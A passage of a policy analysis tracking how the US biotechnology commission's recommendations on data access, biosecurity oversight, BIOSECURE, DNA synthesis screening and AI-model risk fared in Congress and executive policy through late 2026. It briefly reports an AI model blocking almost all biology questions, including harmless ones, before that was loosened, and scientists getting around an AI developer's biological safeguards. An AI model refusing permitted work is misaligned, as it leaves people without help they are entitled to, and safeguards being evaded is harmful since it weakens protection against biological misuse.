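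The commission would build access controls into the Web of Biological Data from the beginning and match them to the sensitivity of each dataset. Medical records would have tight controls, while most data on plants and microbes would stay open. The commission also asks for "special consideration" for functional data, which describe what a biological system does. This distinction is useful because a model would need functional data to design a more dangerous virus.

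However, the commission does not apply the distinction to pathogens. Its examples of sensitive non-human data are manufacturing conditions and farm yields, which companies may want to keep secret. Data on what makes a virus spread would also fall outside its definition of sensitive biological data, because they do not identify anyone. The one-year deadline for sharing AI-ready data would push laboratories toward openness unless they got an exemption.

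The conflict is real but narrow, because nearly all the data the commission wants, from crop genomes to the microbes of Yellowstone, would be of little use to an attacker. A restricted tier for functional data on dangerous pathogens would remove much of the danger while hindering science only modestly, though anything laboratories have already published would remain available.

### One body for biosafety and biosecurity

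Recommendation 4.4a is the commission's main answer to the dangers of biotechnology. NSCEB argues that the government reacts late and has relied on crude tools such as the moratorium, in which everyone stops work because the rules have not kept up. Scientists paused some of their own experiments in the early days of genetic engineering, and after ChatGPT appeared many technology leaders called for a similar pause on large AI experiments. The commission thinks such pauses lose time, money and public trust.

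Another tool is the fixed list, which the Federal Select Agent Program uses to control access to named pathogens and toxins. This works when regulators already know what is dangerous, but it is much less useful against something new, such as a protein that an AI model has just designed. The commission adds that the government does not routinely check whether these tools work, so nobody knows how much safety they provide or how much research they prevent.

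Responsibility is also split among many agencies. Several inspect the same laboratories on different schedules and ask the same questions. The health department, the FBI and the White House all have a role in policy on gene synthesis screening, which was still voluntary in February 2025. The government took 13 years to update its screening guidance and 10 years to modernize its oversight of research that could produce more dangerous pathogens. Many of the agencies see this work as a distraction from their main jobs.

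The commission says Congress must direct the executive branch to fix this, and offers a single new body as "one solution". It would probably sit in the Department of Commerce, which already includes NIST. The body would have five tasks:

- **Finding risks.** It would test equipment and advanced tools in the laboratory, and let researchers report problems without fear of punishment.
- **Funding research.** Projects could include software that estimates how dangerous an unfamiliar DNA sequence is.
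- **Spreading good practice.** It would set common standards for federal funders and help train safety staff.
- **Making and enforcing rules.** It would immediately modernize the pathogen list and enforce gene synthesis screening. It would also license the laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms.
- **Working with other countries.** It would share standards and technical advances that help prevent misuse.

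Enforcement would be the biggest change, because DNA companies could no longer choose whether to screen. A body that also ran its own tests could update the rules as it learned, avoiding another 13-year gap between updates.

The choice of Commerce is more debatable. The commission likes the department's "culture of promoting innovation", but a regulator with that culture may be slow to stop a promising company. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The new body would also need the pathogen expertise of the health and agriculture departments, and transferring it could take years.

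### The absence of duties on AI developers

The recommendations in Chapter 4 would not require AI developers to test their models for biological dangers, report the results or delay a release. Neither would those in the other chapters, which cover areas such as investment, product regulation, defense, trade and the workforce.

NSCEB's staff paper *Policy Options for AIxBio* (2024), the last of the January papers, suggested that Congress have NIST oversee an independent group to assess the risks of AI models. It also proposed guidance on publishing the code of potentially harmful models, and yearly intelligence assessments of the threat. Chapter 4 includes neither the independent group nor the publishing guidance.

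There are good arguments for this restraint. AI changes so fast that a detailed rule could soon be outdated. University laboratories build many design tools but lack the lawyers and testing teams of a large company. An attacker has to turn a design into physical material, so the government can screen DNA orders without knowing which model produced the design. The National Academies committee found that better AI models do not remove the bottleneck in physical production.

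But screening is a weaker defense if AI can design toxins that get past it, and without legal duties the public depends on companies' own decisions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5, because skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut those blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to stop refusing harmless requests, while still barring work in areas such as virology. The change may well have been sensible, but a less careful company would be just as free to make a worse one.

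Outsiders also have trouble checking the companies' judgments. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* assesses the public evidence for Anthropic's rating and notes that the rating depends on labor-intensive tests that outsiders cannot easily repeat. California and the European Union do have rules for the most advanced models, and Anthropic's compliance framework for them covers risk assessment and outside testing.

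The case for independent testing is stronger than the case for leaving it out. Testing would give officials the early warning that the commission says they lack, and it would not require the government to approve every release. The proposed biosecurity body could do this, since its first task includes testing "advanced tools". But a developer could refuse to hand over its model unless the law required it to cooperate.

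## From recommendations to law, April 2025 to December 2026

On 9 April 2025, the day after the commission released its report, its four members from Congress introduced the central proposal as a bill (H.R. 2756 in the House, S. 1387 in the Senate). According to National Law Review's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act Would Implement Recommendations*, the bill would direct the president to run a national biotechnology initiative and would create the NBCO in the White House to coordinate it.

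Congress has not passed the bill, and in July 2026 the commission was still calling for the office. In June 2026, NSCEB reported that the House Appropriations Committee had directed the White House science office to report within 120 days on the resources the initiative would need. The committee also asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to add up federal spending on biotechnology and identify overlaps and gaps in regulation.

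Both requests appear in committee reports rather than in the spending bills. Report language does not legally bind agencies, though they usually comply because the committee controls their budgets. The commission's newsletter overstates its force by saying it has "the weight of law" once a bill leaves committee. The bill itself will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

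### The defense law for fiscal year 2026

The commission did much better with the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Two weeks later, the commission counted 21 provisions in law that reflected its recommendations, and most of them probably came from that act.

The law created a Biotechnology Management Office in the Pentagon and required a departmental biotechnology strategy. It also directed the Pentagon to develop ethical guidance, help companies manufacture biological products for the military, and make its own biological data more useful for training AI. The new office resembles the NBCO but covers a single department. The data provision covers only the Pentagon's data, whereas the commission wanted one standard for large datasets from all federally funded research.

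The use of the NDAA explains much of this. Congress passes an NDAA every year, so supporters of a small proposal can attach it to a bill that is very likely to become law. But the Armed Services Committees, which oversee the Pentagon, write most of the text, and proposals for the health, energy and commerce departments need other committees to agree.

Two parts of the law apply well beyond the military. One restricts American investment in Chinese technology, and the other is section 851, the revised BIOSECURE Act.

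### How the BIOSECURE Act works

Section 851 requires OMB to publish a list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026. Biotechnology companies that the Pentagon has named as Chinese military companies go on the list automatically. OMB can add others if a foreign adversary's government controls them and they pose a security risk, for example by working with that country's military or giving people's genetic data to its government.

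Federal agencies will not be able to buy biotechnology equipment or services from a listed company, or sign a contract with a firm that would use the listed company's products to perform the contract. Recipients of federal grants and loans will not be able to spend that money on those products. A drug company could still use a listed supplier for business that involves no federal contract or grant.

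If officials use all the time available, the ban will start in August or September 2028, several months after the commission's three-year window closes. OMB has 180 days after publishing the list to write guidance, and the officials who maintain federal purchasing rules then have a year to revise them. The ban begins 60 days later for companies on the Pentagon's list and 90 days later for the rest. Existing contracts with companies not on the Pentagon's list get another five years.

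OMB does not appear to have published its list by early November 2026. The commission issued statements when the Pentagon updated its own list in June and when the Treasury proposed new investment rules in October, but its releases up to 4 November include no statement about an OMB list. The Pentagon's list is a partial preview of OMB's. BGI, a Chinese genetic sequencing company, and its affiliate MGI were already on it in January 2025. According to NSCEB, Young welcomed the June 2026 update for identifying biotechnology companies with Chinese military ties.

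### The argument over BIOSECURE

The version the House passed in September 2024, by 306 votes to 81, named five companies: BGI, MGI, Complete Genomics, WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics. The commission had endorsed the proposal that May. Representative Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat whose district was due to get a WuXi Biologics plant, objected that Congress was punishing companies without a clear process for deciding which ones to name. Congress left the proposal out of the defense law for fiscal year 2025.

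The enacted version names no companies. If OMB adds a company to the list on its own judgment, it must notify the company, which has 90 days to respond. This process is fairer than naming companies in the law, and it lets the government add companies that become a problem later. It also gives companies more reason to lobby OMB, and a future administration could apply the criteria loosely.

The ban enacted in section 851 covers every executive agency, while the commission named only some of them in recommendation 2.5b. But the commission also recommended automatically barring biotechnology companies subject to export restrictions, which section 851 doesn't do.

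Supporters argue that federal money should not help companies that could give Americans' genetic data to Beijing, or that China could use to pressure the United States. Opponents worry about drug shortages and higher costs. The five-year grace period partly addresses these concerns, but American firms thought they would need eight years or more to replace WuXi AppTec. A supplier on the Pentagon's list would not get the grace period.

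The ban also leaves much of the dependence on China in place. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that China controls the key starting materials for 94% of amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, and 70% of acetaminophen, a painkiller. Many of the companies that make such basic chemicals would not meet the law's security criteria for being banned. MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update 08.06.26* (2026), a newsletter from a Massachusetts industry group, describes a Senate hearing at which one speaker called BIOSECURE a necessary defensive measure but also asked for investment in American manufacturing. Young has made the same argument. Congress has so far done more to restrict Chinese suppliers than to pay for replacements.

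### Investment rules and the ban on BGI's goods

In January 2025, the Treasury began restricting some American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. The program either bans an investment or requires the investor to notify the government, according to *US updates outbound investment rule, adopts BIOSECURE Act*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk. Congress gave the program a firmer legal basis by passing the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as part of the 2026 defense law.

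On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed adding biotechnology. The rule would subject some deals with Chinese companies to screening and prohibit others (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026, *Axios Future of Health Care*). The rule would be tougher than the commission's plan, which would have started with notification alone. In a press statement, John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, called the decision a victory for the lawmakers who had passed the COINS Act (*Moolenaar*, 2026). Senators Pete Ricketts and Elissa Slotkin had introduced their own Biotech Investment National Security Act (S. 5316) in August (Bergeson, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”*).

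*Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (Liu, 2026) reports that the proposed rule covers many kinds of drugs but not licensing deals. This is a large exception. Rozo told the August hearing that multinational companies had signed more than 150 licensing deals with Chinese biotechnology firms the previous year, worth over $135 billion. Such totals usually include payments that depend on a drug's success, so the Chinese firms may receive much less. Even so, licensing was the commission's best recent evidence of China's rise.

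A week later the administration acted against BGI under a different law. Tang (2026) reports in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* that US customs began blocking goods from BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech on 29 October. The Department of Homeland Security alleges that the companies obtain materials from Xinjiang, in China's far west, or work with the regional government to use forced labor. BGI denies using forced labor, and China's commerce ministry called the ban "political manipulation". The ban took effect immediately and applies to private buyers as well as federal contractors, so it will affect BGI's American sales sooner than section 851 will.

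### Bills on biological data and scale-up

The commission's data proposals reached Congress as separate bills in 2026. The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (H.R. 7907, S. 4069) would direct NIST to set definitions and standards for biological datasets used in AI models. The Web of Biological Data Act (H.R. 9307, S. 4770), which Young, Padilla and two other senators introduced in June, would create the data service of the same name. America's Living Library Act (H.R. 7832, S. 4023) would give the Department of the Interior 180 days to start sequencing the DNA of organisms on public land.

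The Living Library bill has 11 Senate sponsors from both parties, and its endorsers include universities and companies that sell sequencing equipment. NSCEB reported in August that Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company with the same parent, had endorsed all three data bills. Both companies would benefit from more training data. None of the three bills had become law by August.

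The commission's proposal for cloud labs advanced faster because the executive branch acted without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Supporters of the proposal introduced a bill in March 2026 for a national network of laboratories that AI can program. The National Science Foundation later announced a $400 million investment in such a network.

Money for companies has been harder to get. The Independence Investment Fund Act (H.R. 6412) would put the commission's proposed fund in the Treasury rather than under the Department of Commerce. Six months after its introduction, the bill still had no Senate sponsor. Two other House bills would pay for shared test plants, one through the Department of Energy (H.R. 7936) and one through Commerce (H.R. 8918). The BEDROCK Act (H.R. 10164), introduced in August, would require only a senior Commerce official and a review of supply chains and other barriers.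 Other bills cover training, standards for biological measurement, cooperation with allies and the protection of biotechnology as critical infrastructure.

### The bill to require DNA screening

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), from Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar, would do the most to reduce the danger of misuse. It would have the Department of Commerce require DNA manufacturers to screen their customers and orders. The commission says the bill reflects parts of its recommendation for a single biosafety and biosecurity body (4.4a).

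In June 2026, 69 AI and national security leaders, including the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sent a letter urging Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Investigators could use the records to trace an order after an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes what appears to be the same letter, and says it also asks for screening of orders for DNA-making equipment. Some members of the industry's screening consortium signed the letter. They already pay to screen, so a legal requirement would stop competitors from saving money by skipping screening.

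The AI companies' support is welcome, but the bills would require little of them because the duties would fall on DNA manufacturers. Anthropic went further in a separate proposal in June, suggesting that developers of the most advanced models should have to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. The Congressional Research Service also lists a Senate bill, S. 3952, that addresses the use of AI to develop biological and chemical weapons. In mid-November it still described these bills as options for Congress.

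### Presidential policy under Biden and Trump

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required companies to report safety tests of the most powerful models to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the reporting threshold was 10^23 computing operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. The order also led to an April 2024 screening framework that would require researchers with federal life-science funding to buy DNA from suppliers that attested to screening their orders.

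Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. In March he revoked Biden's 2022 order on biotechnology, which had set up much of the existing coordination between agencies. The commission published its call for a stronger White House office three weeks later.

On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research. It suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, until a new policy was ready. A Biden policy on such research was due to take effect the next day. The order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework and 120 days to do the same for the research policy. The research policy took them about 14 months and the screening framework about 18. For much of that time, laboratories had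 only the old framework, which the president had ordered officials to rewrite.

The research policy, titled *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026. Biden's version relied on institutions and funders to review risky experiments and decide which could proceed with safeguards, while Trump's emphasizes stopping them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy covers plans to make or modify a dangerous pathogen designed on a computer. It still allows the computer work itself, including building a model that could design new pathogens, unless a country or other entity of concern is involved, so a scientist could publish such a model but not carry out dangerous experiments based on its designs.

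The screening policy followed on 5 November 2026. Everyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check customers and sequences. Certification should improve on Biden's framework, which let suppliers vouch for themselves, but its value depends on standards and tests that NIST has yet to write.

Biden and Trump both chose to enforce screening through federal research funding. They differ more on AI. Biden wanted developers to report what their models could do, while Trump's biosecurity policies mostly do not address such reporting.

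### The gaps in the new policies

A DNA supplier can still sell unscreened sequences to a customer who has no federal funding. Many suppliers will probably screen every order, because running one system is simpler and they want federally funded customers. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would address this by requiring suppliers themselves to screen. A law would also be harder to undo than a policy, which a president can revoke, as both of Biden's orders show.

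Congress has not created the single body that the commission wanted. The Congressional Research Service notes that the only enforceable federal penalties specific to biosafety and biosecurity are in the Federal Select Agent Program. AI developers have no duties under the screening policy, and no federal law broadly regulates their models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that working scientists had got around its biological safeguards, including restrictions on access from certain regions, but it did not claim that the scientists meant harm.

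The Senate's version of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would partly fill this gap. According to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026), section 1654 would require the Pentagon to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models. The Pentagon could not buy models inconsistent with that framework. A developer could avoid the requirement by not selling to the military, but few leading companies would want to give up such a large customer. The section goes further than anything the commission recommended on AI developers in 2025.

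### The state of the next defense law

The 2027 defense bill contains several other measures the commission supports. According to NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026), the House committee's version includes prizes for biotechnology research, a cloud lab pilot program and annual reports on supply chain dependence. The Senate committee would also bar certain organizations that work with the Pentagon from giving sensitive synthetic biology information to foreign entities of concern, and it asks for a review of whether military product specifications put biological materials at a disadvantage.

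The defense policy bill has had an unusually difficult year. Senate Democrats blocked it in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its version that month by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

Congress had still not passed a final defense bill on 3 December. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, report that Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step that day toward combining it with a stopgap spending bill. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December. Thune said the defense bill was ready to pass if it could be attached to another bill, but talks on the package continued. It is not yet clear whether the final bill will include the section on AI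 models.

### Counting the results

In its latest available count, from 1 August 2026, the commission reported that Congress had enacted 26 provisions reflecting 25 of the 49 recommendations "either in full or in part". Forty recommendations had seen some bipartisan action in the House or Senate, and the White House had included nine in its actions.

The figure measures how many of the commission's ideas have reached the law in some form, so it does not show that the government has carried out half the report. A provision that covers only the Pentagon can count toward a recommendation meant for the whole government, and an order to write a strategy can count the same as a ban. The figure is still impressive for an advisory body only 16 months after its report.

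Progress also slowed. The number of enacted provisions rose from 21 in January to 25 in April, by NSCEB's count, and 26 in June, then stayed there through August. Between June and August, the number of recommendations with some action in Congress rose from 35 to 40. Members were introducing bills faster than Congress was passing them, and the 2027 defense bill is the best remaining chance to enact more provisions before the commission closes.

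### Plans for 2027

The commission has spent part of its last year preparing others to take over its work. It has published draft bills that no member of Congress has yet introduced, so that a new sponsor can start from finished text. It also keeps a public tracker of its recommendations and planned to publicize what partner organizations would do in 2027. By September it had visited 27 states to build support outside Washington.

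The commission's September newsletter did not name a successor. The four members from Congress are the obvious people to continue the legislative work, and two of them, Senators Young and Padilla, have terms that run until January 2029. The House also has a BIOtech Caucus, which had 62 members in June 2026. Democrats will take control of the House in January, but most of the commission's bills have sponsors from both parties, so the change need not stop them. The Pentagon's new biotechnology office will remain, but it has no authority over other departments. Without the NBCO, no office outside Congress will have the job of pursuing all 49 recommendations.
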